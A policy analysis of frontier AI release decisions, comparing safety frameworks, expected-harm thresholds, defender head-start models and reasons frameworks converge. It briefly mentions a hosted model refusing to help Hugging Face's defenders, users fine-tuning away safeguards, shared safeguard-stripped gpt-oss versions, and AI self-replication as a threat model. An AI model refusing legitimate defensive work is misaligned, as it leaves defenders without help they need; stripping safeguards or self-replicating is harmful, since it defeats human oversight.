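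The example assumes that all five developers have the same dangerous model at the same time. AISI's estimates suggest that the leading open models arrive months after the closed ones they match. During that time, the closed model's developer can help defenders fix flaws, so its gate still does some good even if another developer has none. But the gate only provides a delay, which shrinks as open models catch up with closed ones.

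The curse also concerns people who want the same thing but make different errors. Z.ai may instead value open access more than Anthropic does, or expect to make money from it, and better estimates would not settle that kind of disagreement.

Bostrom and his coauthors suggest several ways to avoid the curse, including discussing the decision first and treating other people's restraint as evidence. A developer that sees four rivals keep similar models closed should wonder whether it has missed a danger. That evidence is weaker if the rivals were protecting their sales, as Meta and OpenAI may have been. Deferring to the group can also block a useful release because others misjudged it.

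One mistaken release can also make the next one more likely, by raising the baseline for marginal risk or activating a rival's competitor clause.

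## What commentators propose, and what critics would use instead

Several researchers outside the companies have proposed rules that every developer would follow, because one developer without a release gate can undo much of what the others' gates achieve. Some critics reply that a gate based on ability measures the wrong thing, and others that developers should have to justify withholding a model rather than releasing it. Two mathematical studies from 2026 examine who gets a model first and whom a restriction slows down.

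### Proposals for a gate

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published as the first safety frameworks were appearing, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some models would soon be too risky to publish, at least at first. They accepted that openness had so far brought large net benefits in software and AI. But they expected this to change for models that could cause serious physical harm or disrupt essential parts of society, for example by helping people make biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

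They set no level of ability at which this would happen. Their rule is to compare publication with other ways of sharing a model. Suppose that publishing the weights would bring $30 million in benefits and $10 million in harm, while a monitored API would bring $25 million in benefits and almost no harm. Publication would do more good than harm, but the API would leave society about $5 million better off than publication would.

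The comparison depends on how many of the benefits of openness an API can provide. Seger and colleagues say openness brings outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI. A developer can provide much of the scrutiny by letting auditors examine a private model. Sharing control this way is harder, because the company can withdraw access. The researchers suggest giving the public a say in how companies develop AI, and admit their alternatives have shortcomings.

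In 2024 Holden Karnofsky described a simpler rule, the if-then commitment. If a model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer must have specified protections in place, and it delays the model if they are not ready. Most safety frameworks have this form. The rule works well when test results are clear, but it needs an addition for cases when nobody can tell whether the model has the ability.

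In that case, Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer, which could publish weights only with credible evidence that the risks are under control. They argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far is no evidence of safety, since people may discover a dangerous ability only after downloading the model. They also point out that users can accidentally weaken a model's protections when they fine-tune it.

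| Proposal | What triggers the gate | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues | Publication carries more risk than its extra benefits justify | Keeps the weights private at first and shares the model in other ways |
| Karnofsky | The model has a stated dangerous ability | Adds stated protections, or delays |
| Özcan and colleagues | Nobody has shown that the risks are under control | Withholds or restricts the weights |

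One objection to the last proposal is that it might block every release, because nobody can prove a model safe. Özcan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by limiting the rule to advanced models. Among the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times the size of others, and a small, cheap model needs much less evidence of safety than a large one. But Özcan and colleagues don't settle how much evidence a large model needs.

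All three proposals also need a way to reach developers that don't want to take part. Seger and colleagues want governments to enforce safety measures through liability, licensing or fines. But a national law does little about weights published abroad, and Özcan and colleagues found no international agreement on when to open a model. The February 2025 Paris AI summit declaration, which the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, endorsed open-source AI for the public without addressing advanced models separately.

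The commentators' ties to developers vary. Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board and joined Anthropic in 2025, so his support for the rule is not an outsider's. Seger and colleagues worked mainly at universities and policy institutes, and none listed an AI developer as an affiliation. But they thanked Irene Solaiman, lead author of a 2019 report on the staged release of GPT-2, for her comments, and they also recommend staged release. Özcan and colleagues work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

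### Expected harm as a common measure

Companies' thresholds are hard to compare because some describe an ability and others describe the damage it might cause. Anterola and colleagues propose converting the thresholds for misuse into expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They do this for a world without AI and again for a world with the model. The difference is the harm the model adds. They multiply that harm by the exposure factor for the kind of release.

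Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 ransomware attacks a year on small medical clinics. Two percent succeed, and each success costs $100,000, so the expected harm is $20 million. A new model, offered through a public API, would raise attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3 percent, increasing the expected harm by $16 million to $36 million. The table applies exposure factors in the range the researchers assume, with an invented limit of $10 million.

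| Kind of release | Exposure factor | Harm added per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $32 million | Withhold |
| Public API | 1 | $16 million | Withhold |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.6 | $9.6 million | Allow |
| Vetted users only | 0.01 | $160,000 | Allow |

This threshold depends on the kind of release, so a developer that passed the test for a filtered API would need a new decision before publishing the weights.

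The researchers tried the method on a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They divided the estimated $500 billion annual cost of cybercrime among ten kinds of attack and chose figures for each that add up to the total. For phishing and stolen accounts, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, a 10 percent success rate and a $10,000 loss per success, which comes to $80 billion. They then assumed that the model would lead to 16 million more attempts, of which 12 percent would succeed, adding $19.2 billion.

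Across all ten kinds of attack, a public API would add $67.9 billion a year in harm, a filtered API $39.3 billion, and access for vetted users about $320 million. Anterola and colleagues compared these totals with California's SB 53, which treats an incident as catastrophic at $1 billion in property damage. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what a public API allows.

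They rightly call these figures illustrative. The exposure factors are their own estimates, not based on data. The $1 billion in the law refers to a single incident, while their total covers a year of mostly small crimes. About 73 percent of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed a simulated attack on a company network would still add $49.9 billion in harm, so a $1 billion limit would not single out the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

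The calculation also leaves out defenders' gains from the model. To check how much this matters, the researchers assumed that better defenses cancel all the added harm from common crimes, and about $18 billion still remained. But they apply the model's success rate only to the additional attempts, as if existing criminals would get no better, which makes their estimate too low. In the clinic example, this method would count 2,000 attempts and $6 million in added harm, while the full formula gives $16 million.

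Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, because the dollar figures are so uncertain. A developer would need stronger protections once its model completed the whole attack within a fixed computing budget. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten, and Mythos Preview in six of ten. A shared threshold would have covered both GPT-5.5, which OpenAI treated as High, and the more capable Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

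The researchers don't want one lucky run to decide the result, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the interval they chose, this adds no protection, because even one success in ten runs puts the lower end at about 0.25 percent, which is still above zero. Bad luck can also hide an ability, since a model that succeeds one time in five has an 11 percent chance of failing ten times in a row.

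### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues give no comparable threshold for biological weapons. Cybercrime is common enough that researchers can check estimates against records. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts can only make careful guesses about how many people will try, how often they will succeed, and how many people an attack will kill, and they have no record of attacks to test those guesses against.

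An attack also has several steps, and AI may help least with the hardest ones. Suppose a group has a 50 percent chance of making a workable plan, then a 2 percent chance of producing the agent and a 10 percent chance of spreading it. Its overall chance of success is 0.1 percent. A model that made a workable plan certain would raise that to only 0.2 percent, while one that raised the chance of production to 20 percent would raise it to 1 percent.

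Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning. The researchers found no test that covers the whole chain, that other groups have validated, and that leading models have not mastered. They also warn against relying on the hard steps to stop an attacker. An attacker may have more than one way to complete a step, and if two independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent. Laboratory automation and biological design tools may also make the hard steps easier.

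They do describe how a future threshold could work. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each hard step and how unsure they are. A computer would then combine many random draws from those estimates. The threshold might apply if the 90th percentile of the results showed a doubling in the chance of success, so a developer would have to act on a one in ten chance that its model at least doubles that chance. The three companies that acted in 2025 because they were unsure about biological risks had not stated any such probability.

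For automated AI research, the same researchers looked for a minimum that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could all accept. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress over a year, and OpenAI's is about five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If "several" means three, both thresholds amount to 12 months of extra progress, because a year at double speed produces 24 months' worth and three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months' worth.

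Anterola and colleagues propose the fivefold rate as the common minimum. They estimate that Anthropic's progress in the months before Mythos Preview was 2.66 times its earlier rate. That is well below their proposed minimum but above Anthropic's own threshold of a doubling, which also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the gain. A minimum based on what every company already accepts tends to be as lenient as the most lenient company's threshold.

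### Marginal risk and openness as the default

A model can have a dangerous ability and still add little risk. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reports that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others argue that the risk of an open model must be measured against its substitutes. They also attribute the benefits and harms of open weights to the same two features: users can customize the model, and developers can hardly monitor it.

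The expected-harm method subtracts the harm that would occur in a world without AI. Critics who care about marginal risk would also subtract the harm that available models already make possible. If a rival's model had already raised the annual harm to clinics from $20 million to $32 million, the new model's public API would add $4 million, which is under the $10 million limit.

Used alone, that figure allows risk creep. Anterola and colleagues' fixed baseline avoids this but might lead a developer to withhold a model that adds almost nothing to existing risk. A developer therefore needs both figures, as OpenAI's researchers concluded after testing gpt-oss.

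People who treat openness as the default want developers to justify withholding a model. Seger and colleagues trace this view to software, where programmers have shared code for decades and many regard openness as a professional value. Shared code has lowered costs, weakened monopolies and let strangers find and fix mistakes. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run, but they found few studies of open-weight models.

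Mark Zuckerberg applied a similar idea to safety in his August 2026 essay, which presented wide distribution as a protection and warned against closed AI. Meta has an interest in this conclusion. Commey notes that Meta's earlier case for its Llama models was as much about business as safety, and that the company acknowledged it would benefit if many people built on the models. Meta's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, though, and smaller organizations do need tools to defend themselves.

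Seger and colleagues give several reasons why experience with software may not apply to AI models. Someone who finds a mistake in ordinary code can often fix it, but researchers may need a lot of time and computing power to find a flaw in an AI model, and may not know how to fix it. Even if there is a fix, attackers have a strong incentive to keep the flawed version.

For these reasons, wide distribution looks much safer for some dangers than for others. If thousands of programmers use an open model to find flaws in their own code, they can fix many of them before anyone exploits them. But wide access to a model that helps people make a virus gives hospitals no comparable way to protect every patient in advance. An argument for openness based on software security therefore doesn't show that a developer should publish a model with dangerous biological abilities.

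### A head start for defenders

Even in software, giving everyone the same model may not help defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a mathematical game. A developer can release a new model to everyone immediately, withhold it, or give it only to defenders for a chosen number of weeks before releasing it to everyone. Attackers and defenders then compete over the same software flaws.

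Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on its AI model. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, though they can also wait for the fix and use it to locate the flaw. About 11 percent of users install a fix each week, so protecting everyone takes roughly nine weeks.

Nobody has measured these weekly chances. The researchers had GPT-5.1 play five different security experts, who estimated the chances from published tests. For a single flaw, and leaving out attackers who study the fix, the estimates imply these average times:

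| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, both become faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. When only the defender gets it, the defender finishes about one and a half weeks before the attacker.

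The full game gave similar results. As both sides moved together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and defenders were hardly better off. For the release of Mythos Preview, when the sides competed over two flaws, the best policy was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. Attacks were then about a fifth less frequent than with immediate release. Project Glasswing followed much the same plan. Landolt and colleagues conclude that safety frameworks concentrate too much on whether to release a model and neglect the order in which people get it.

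For each of four successive model releases, a head start was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of simulations. These percentages reflect only uncertainty about the estimated chances. All five "experts" were the same language model, so they may share mistakes that the simulations do not account for. The researchers also had no data on how much a developer loses from a delay. Some head start was best for Mythos Preview at every level of loss they tried, but its length depended on the loss, and with only one flaw the best length was 12 weeks.

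The game simplifies the defenders' position too, treating them as a single group that can see how far the attackers have got. The researchers point out that this makes defenders look stronger than they are. It also hides the difference between a large company invited to use the model early and a small one that has to wait for the public release.

Timing does not remove the need for a threshold. The same simulations favored a head start for OpenAI's o4-mini over GPT-4o, with a median length of 25 weeks, even though the panel gave o4-mini only a 7 percent weekly chance of writing an exploit. The estimated reduction in attacks was 41 percent, compared with 23 percent for Mythos Preview. A developer that followed the game's results would delay almost every improved model by months unless it had another rule for deciding which models are worth delaying.

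The most important assumption is that attackers cannot get the new model, or anything equally good, until the head start ends, whether by stealing its weights, training another model on its answers or downloading a rival's open model. That is hard to take for granted after GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

### Whom a restriction slows

Commey drops that assumption and asks how long different groups would take to find a substitute for a restricted model. Well-resourced attackers, such as governments and organized criminals, might steal one or pay someone for access. Small companies and volunteer programmers may have no such option. Casual attackers, who have few resources, would mostly wait until somebody published a model.

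The analysis assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time. In its main example, well-resourced attackers need 1.05 years on average and defenders need 1.43. After a year, about 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still have no substitute. Immediate publication would help those people and nearly all the casual attackers.

Whether withholding a model makes sense therefore depends partly on which attackers the developer fears. If a foreign intelligence agency already has an equally good model, a restriction keeps the new one from defenders without slowing the agency. If the main danger is thousands of unskilled criminals, the same restriction might prevent much harm. A capability threshold cannot distinguish these cases, because the model's abilities are the same in both.

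Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a head start works. Defenders have to put protections in place before the head start ends and before attackers find a substitute:

chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders put protections in place, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the head start in years. In the main example (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95), a 24-week head start succeeds 58 percent of the time. If attackers could not find a substitute, as Landolt and colleagues assume, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and quick attackers (λ = 4), even a one-year head start would succeed only 11 percent of the time.

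Commey scores whole policies by combining the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and a one-time penalty for releases that cannot be undone. The scores in the table are for the main example, and higher is better. The percentages come from trying 2,048 combinations of assumptions, first within moderate ranges and then within wider ones.

| Policy | Score | Best policy, moderate ranges | Best policy, wider ranges |
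|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages depend on the ranges someone chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Within a narrower set, controlled access was best only 7.7 percent of the time. The changes inside the moderate ranges are more informative. Controlled access was best in 2.5 percent of cases when casual misuse was lowest and 38.2 percent when it was highest. The share of cases where open weights with safeguards was best rose from 26.8 to 60.4 percent as additional defenders became more productive. This supports Zuckerberg's view, provided wider access brings in people who fix problems that a smaller group would miss.

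Open weights with safeguards succeed in Commey's analysis, even though users can remove the safeguards, because Commey assumes that skilled attackers will do so but many casual ones won't bother. In the main example, the safeguards prevent 62 percent of casual misuse. That figure could be much too high when people share versions with the safeguards already removed, as they did with gpt-oss, because a casual attacker then only has to download a different file.

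The analysis also favors openness in one respect, because open weights bring larger general benefits than controlled access in every combination tested, although the size of the advantage varies. But the main example assigns a one-time penalty to irreversible release and none to controlled access. That penalty is an input, so the calculation cannot show how bad an irreversible mistake would be. Someone who fears a small chance of an enormous disaster would enter a much larger number and might get a different answer.

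Even the waiting times that the analysis depends on are unknown. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, but some attackers may steal a model sooner, and others may be unable to run an open one when it appears. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it opened hosted access, but recommended running the model on at least 64 specialized chips. Many small companies and casual attackers could download the weights but not run them.

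Commey would have developers list the groups a decision affects and estimate how long each would need to find a substitute. Commey would also have them tie any head start to what defenders finish during it, such as tested fixes, and plan for cases where a hosted model refuses to help defenders, as happened to Hugging Face. A developer could offer verified responders an emergency mode, or an organization could set up a suitable model on its own computers in advance, and neither would require publishing new weights.

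## What the cases share, and why they resemble one another

Since 2019, developers have made release decisions that are hard to reverse, and many of those decisions look alike. The table compares five groups of these decisions. Six rows cover the parts of a gate, and the last three show whether the developers in each group agreed on form, level and decision.

| | GPT-2 and similar models, 2019 | Biology filters, 2025 | Open weights at OpenAI and Meta | Cyber limits, 2026 | Chinese open models, 2026 |
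|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Fake news and abuse | Biological weapons | Biological, chemical and cyberattacks | Attacks on well-protected software | Mainly cyberattacks |
| Threshold | None | Close at Anthropic and OpenAI, different at Google | Different | At OpenAI only | At DeepSeek only |
| Test | Different | Much the same | OpenAI retrained its model; Meta has reported no such test | Similar | Mostly unpublished |
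| Protection | From delay to none | Filters | Low ability at OpenAI, safety training at Meta | Dangerous abilities for selected users only | Delay, weaker abilities or closed weights |
| Who decides | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Exceptions | None written | For rivals with weaker protections | Comparison with other open models | None reported | DeepSeek's levels move with rivals' models |
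| Agree on form? | Barely | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Agree on level? | No | Partly | No | No | Unclear |
| Agree on decision? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The developers agreed least on level, yet in three of the five groups they made much the same decision. They also judged their own models every time, though nothing about an irreversible release requires that. A drug company, for example, runs its own trials, but a regulator decides whether it may sell the drug.

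The developers may have faced the same problem and found the same answer, copied one another, or given way to the same outside pressure. All three could be true at once, but each would leave different evidence.

### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Economists studied a similar problem long before large language models existed. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when to develop land if its future value in its natural state is uncertain. Claude Henry published a related analysis of investment the same year. An owner who leaves a forest standing can still clear it next year, but can't easily restore it after clearing it. Waiting therefore has an option value, which is what the owner gains by learning more before choosing. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses that delay has no value of this kind if it brings no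 new information.

Testing a model before release works in the same way. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it brings $10 million in benefits, and if it is dangerous it also does L million dollars of harm. A test costs $1 million, catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10 percent of safe ones. A developer that tests first will release the model 83 percent of the time. In 81 percent of cases the model is safe and passes, and in 2 percent it is dangerous and slips through. In millions of dollars, the choices are worth:

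- releasing at once: 10 − 0.1L
- testing first: 8.3 − 1 − 0.02L = 7.3 − 0.02L
- never releasing: 0

| Harm if the model is dangerous | Release at once | Test first | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | **$8 million** | $6.9 million | 0 |
| $100 million | 0 | **$5.3 million** | 0 |
| $400 million | −$30 million | −$0.7 million | **0** |

Testing is the best choice when L is between about 34 and 365. Below that range, the harm the test prevents is smaller than the combined loss from running the test and forgoing the benefits of the releases it stops. Above it, even a 2 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model is too high.

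Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula for option value. If B is the net benefit of a release and E means the average over everything that might be true, then in this example:

option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

When L is 100, the average benefit of release is zero, so a developer that must decide now can expect to gain nothing from either choice. If it could find out for free whether the model was dangerous, it would release the model in the 90 percent of cases where it was safe, and could expect to gain $9 million. The option value is therefore $9 million, of which the imperfect test provides $5.3 million after costs.

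The case for testing is much weaker if the developer can undo the release. Suppose it could withdraw a hosted model after only a tenth of the harm had occurred. Ignoring the benefits lost by withdrawing it, testing would be better than immediate release only if L were more than about 338, ten times the earlier figure. A developer that reasons this way should set a stricter standard for releasing open weights than for releasing a model through an API.

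The example also shows how people who disagree about the danger can support the same gate. If L is 200, testing is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance that the model is dangerous between about 1.3 and 17 percent. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made this argument in words. It was meant to appeal both to people who thought AI could be extremely dangerous and to those who thought it was too early to worry, since a developer would stop only if tests found something. This appeal seems to have limits, because someone who puts the chance at 30 percent would rather not release the model at all.

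A shared problem can therefore explain why developers' rules take the same form, but it gives no reason to expect those rules to set the same limit on ability. A developer that expects $50 million in harm and one that expects $300 million should both test, but they would probably disagree about how much ability is too much.

The argument also depends on having a good test. If the test caught only 30 percent of dangerous models because of poor elicitation, testing would be the best choice only for L between about 73 and 111. Many developers that now use a gate would then do better to release immediately or not at all, depending on how much harm they feared.

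So far, the developer learns about the danger without releasing anything. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, also consider cases where people can learn the consequences only by acting. An oil company may have to drill off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, which strengthens the case for drilling at least one well. They thought such cases were less common in environmental decisions, because biologists can study a forest's plants without felling the trees.

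AI developers are in both positions. They can learn a lot from private tests, but some uses of a model appear only when many people try it. A limited hosted release is like an exploratory well, since the developer can watch what happens and stop. The developer learns much less from publishing the weights, which supports Thinking Machines Lab's proposal to start with an API.

Waiting can do lasting damage too. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids spending that may turn out to be unnecessary but lets the planet keep warming. A developer that holds back a model good at finding software flaws leaves those flaws in place, and an attacker with a different tool may find them first. As Fisher and Hanemann point out, Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible step can still be the right one, because other considerations may outweigh its irreversibility.

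Developers give irreversibility as a reason for their rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* says frameworks are most needed for dangers that are credible, severe, fast-moving or irreversible, and greater than those of existing tools. "Irreversible" here refers to the harm, such as a pandemic, rather than to the release of a model. This helps explain why the frameworks cover closed models as well as open ones.

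### How the frameworks spread

A dozen companies could each have worked through this reasoning alone and arrived at similar frameworks, but they could also have borrowed from one another or from a common source. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, and it is severe for safety frameworks. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in several hundred societies, and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had developed their customs independently. If some had borrowed a custom from their neighbors or inherited it from a common ancestor, counting every society separately would exaggerate how many times people had invented it.

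| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic's first policy takes effect |
| September 26, 2023 | METR, then called ARC Evals, publishes its general concept |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first framework |
| By May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its own |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at the Seoul summit |
| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese developers sign separate commitments |
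| February 2025 | The Seoul companies' frameworks are due |
| August 2025 | METR releases a template that any developer can copy |

METR's concept came out a week after Anthropic's policy, but the policy was based on it. Anthropic wrote that it designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach and said it hoped the policy would inspire other companies.

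METR's text already called for most of what a modern release gate contains: limits on dangerous abilities, protections to match, tests that give early warning, a pause if the protections fall short, and ways for outsiders to check that the company keeps its word. Its two main examples of danger were biological weapons and AI systems that copy themselves and acquire resources.

The text even allowed a developer to continue if it thought the danger from other companies' progress was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. The competitor clauses that Anthropic and OpenAI had in 2025 also required them to acknowledge what they were doing.

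The people involved overlapped as well. METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the framing and language. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, and METR was part of it, under the name ARC Evals, until becoming a separate nonprofit in December 2023. He was also one of the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. METR's concept and Anthropic's policy should therefore not be treated as two separate discoveries.

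Anthropic did add ideas from elsewhere. It modeled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic noted an important difference in that the highest biosafety levels cover existing diseases, while it had to write rules for models nobody had built. It also measured risk against a world without other companies' advanced AI, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

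METR's influence on OpenAI is harder to establish. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, which left time for influence, but the order alone does not prove any. OpenAI had been thinking about dangerous releases since GPT-2, as had the former employees who helped found Anthropic. The two companies' frameworks may therefore resemble each other for reasons that predate METR's concept.

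For some later frameworks, there is direct evidence of why they resemble others. G42 says it built its framework in collaboration with SaferAI and METR, both of which also assess frameworks. G42 is one of only six companies whose frameworks have all nine elements in METR's comparison, which is less surprising given that METR helped write G42's.

The comparisons then became guides for the next companies. A Frontier Model Forum brief listed the components of a good framework, drawing on the Seoul commitments, expert advice and the frameworks its members had already published. The Forum called the list a "preliminary consensus among member firms" and offered it as a starting point for others.

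METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a nearly complete framework with a few blanks to fill in, and METR gave up its copyright so that any company could use it. METR drew mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and partly on its own comparison of existing frameworks. The draft's biology threshold presumes that a model is dangerous if it scores about as well on biology tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It uses those models as the benchmark because their developers had added protections as a precaution.

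A company that adopts this threshold therefore also adopts three other companies' doubts about their own models. METR allowed for a change if later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, pointed the other way. A trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026 found that novices got at most modest help, so a company that copied the template in 2025 would have had reason to reconsider the threshold.

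Shared wording also suggests copying if the need to test before an irreversible release doesn't explain it, just as the same odd spelling mistake in two students' exams suggests copying more than the same correct answer does. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all call their upper levels "High" and "Critical", but they may have taken those words from security experts, who have long rated software flaws as low, medium, high or critical. A better clue is that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their biological attacker as someone with a basic technical background, when they could have chosen a farmer, a nurse or a PhD chemist.

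Companies found it easy to copy the structure of a framework, but there were no agreed measurements for them to use. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) found substantial disparities among the frameworks, and capability levels defined so loosely that reasonable people could disagree about whether a model had reached one. He proposed that standards bodies draw up a common list of "precursory capabilities", the simpler abilities a model needs before it can do something dangerous.

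### Pressure from governments and peers

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field become alike because they give in to pressure from governments and others they depend on, imitate successful peers when they are unsure what to do, and hire people with the same training and professional networks. A practice can spread in these ways even if it doesn't work well, since a company may adopt it because going without it would look irresponsible.

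AI developers fit this description closely. Nobody knows how to measure catastrophic risk well, so the companies are tempted to copy one another, and they consult many of the same outside experts. Since 2024, governments have also asked them for frameworks.

The British and South Korean governments secured the Seoul commitments from companies in countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the companies' promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The companies were to set those thresholds, in consultation with governments and others, before a summit in France in February 2025.

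The promise clearly increased the number of published frameworks. Only three of the 16 companies had a detailed framework when they signed, according to the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025 there were twelve frameworks. The promise had less effect on what companies would do, since only eight of the twelve frameworks had any condition for halting development. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a document much more easily than they can tell whether it would stop work on a valuable model.

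Later laws and government schemes also push companies toward the same form.

| Scheme | What it asks of developers | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publish a framework, and stop if the risk stays too high | The developer, with advice |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Define measurable levels of risk, including one that the model has not reached | The developer |
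| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that describes its thresholds | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | The developer |
| US pre-release testing (2026) | Voluntarily give the government early access to leading models | Not public |

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it requires levels defined at least partly by a model's abilities, but each company can choose where to set them. For example, if a company's model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours, the company could set its next level at 16 hours or at 80. Either would count as a measurable level that the model had not reached. An early draft, Pistillo notes, asked companies to use a comparable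 scale where possible. That would do more to make companies' levels similar. SB 53 also lets each company set its own levels.

Pressure and copying are hard to separate here, because the laws partly copy the companies' policies. METR had hoped for this in 2023, when it expected a few developers to adopt policies within months, outsiders to compare and criticize them, and governments to draw on the experience when they wrote regulations. Governments also influenced the companies. Anthropic's first policy cited proposals from the UK, the EU and the United States, and METR mentioned that a British minister and a California state senator were already discussing responsible scaling.

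The US testing scheme could make companies more alike without outsiders knowing why. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished its testing framework by early August but had not published it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive".

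If two companies later restrict similar models, outsiders might mistake this for two separate judgments when both had followed the same confidential advice. The scheme may also have had little influence, since it is voluntary and Trump had canceled an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without seeing the framework or the results.

### Which explanation fits which case

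Copying best explains why the written frameworks resemble one another, and government pressure explains why so many appeared after the Seoul summit. A company that had decided on its own that it needed conditions for release would not have had to wait for a summit, although some of the later companies may not have had a model worth testing until then.

The shared problem explains OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 better than imitation or legal pressure does, because in 2019 no AI company had a safety framework to copy and no law required OpenAI to hold the model back. The groups that built similar models later that year could already see what OpenAI had done, so their caution was partly imitation.

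In biology, different explanations fit different parts of the gate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed thresholds through the Frontier Model Forum and used some of the same tests, so contact explains much of the similarity in their threshold levels and evidence. They might well have all added filters even if they had never spoken, because filters were a small burden compared with the harm they feared. But they acted in sequence, in May, July and August 2025, so OpenAI and Google could also have followed Anthropic's example.

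The best evidence that the companies face a shared problem is that Meta tests open and closed releases differently. Its framework requires it to retrain a model in dangerous fields before publishing the weights, but Meta left that test out when it assessed the closed version of Muse Spark. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, because attackers would have the weights. If the companies had only been copying a standard procedure or trying to look responsible, they would have had less reason to match the test to the kind of release. The shared problem explains the form of the test, but not why the companies chose to open particular models.

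Imitation also doesn't fully explain the cyber restrictions of 2026. OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold a year before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so it can't have based the threshold on Anthropic's decision. Anthropic restricted its model without having a cyber threshold. Both companies had seen a model break into real software, and both could limit access because they kept the weights private. But OpenAI had five months to study Project Glasswing before it released Astra, and may have copied some of the project's arrangements.

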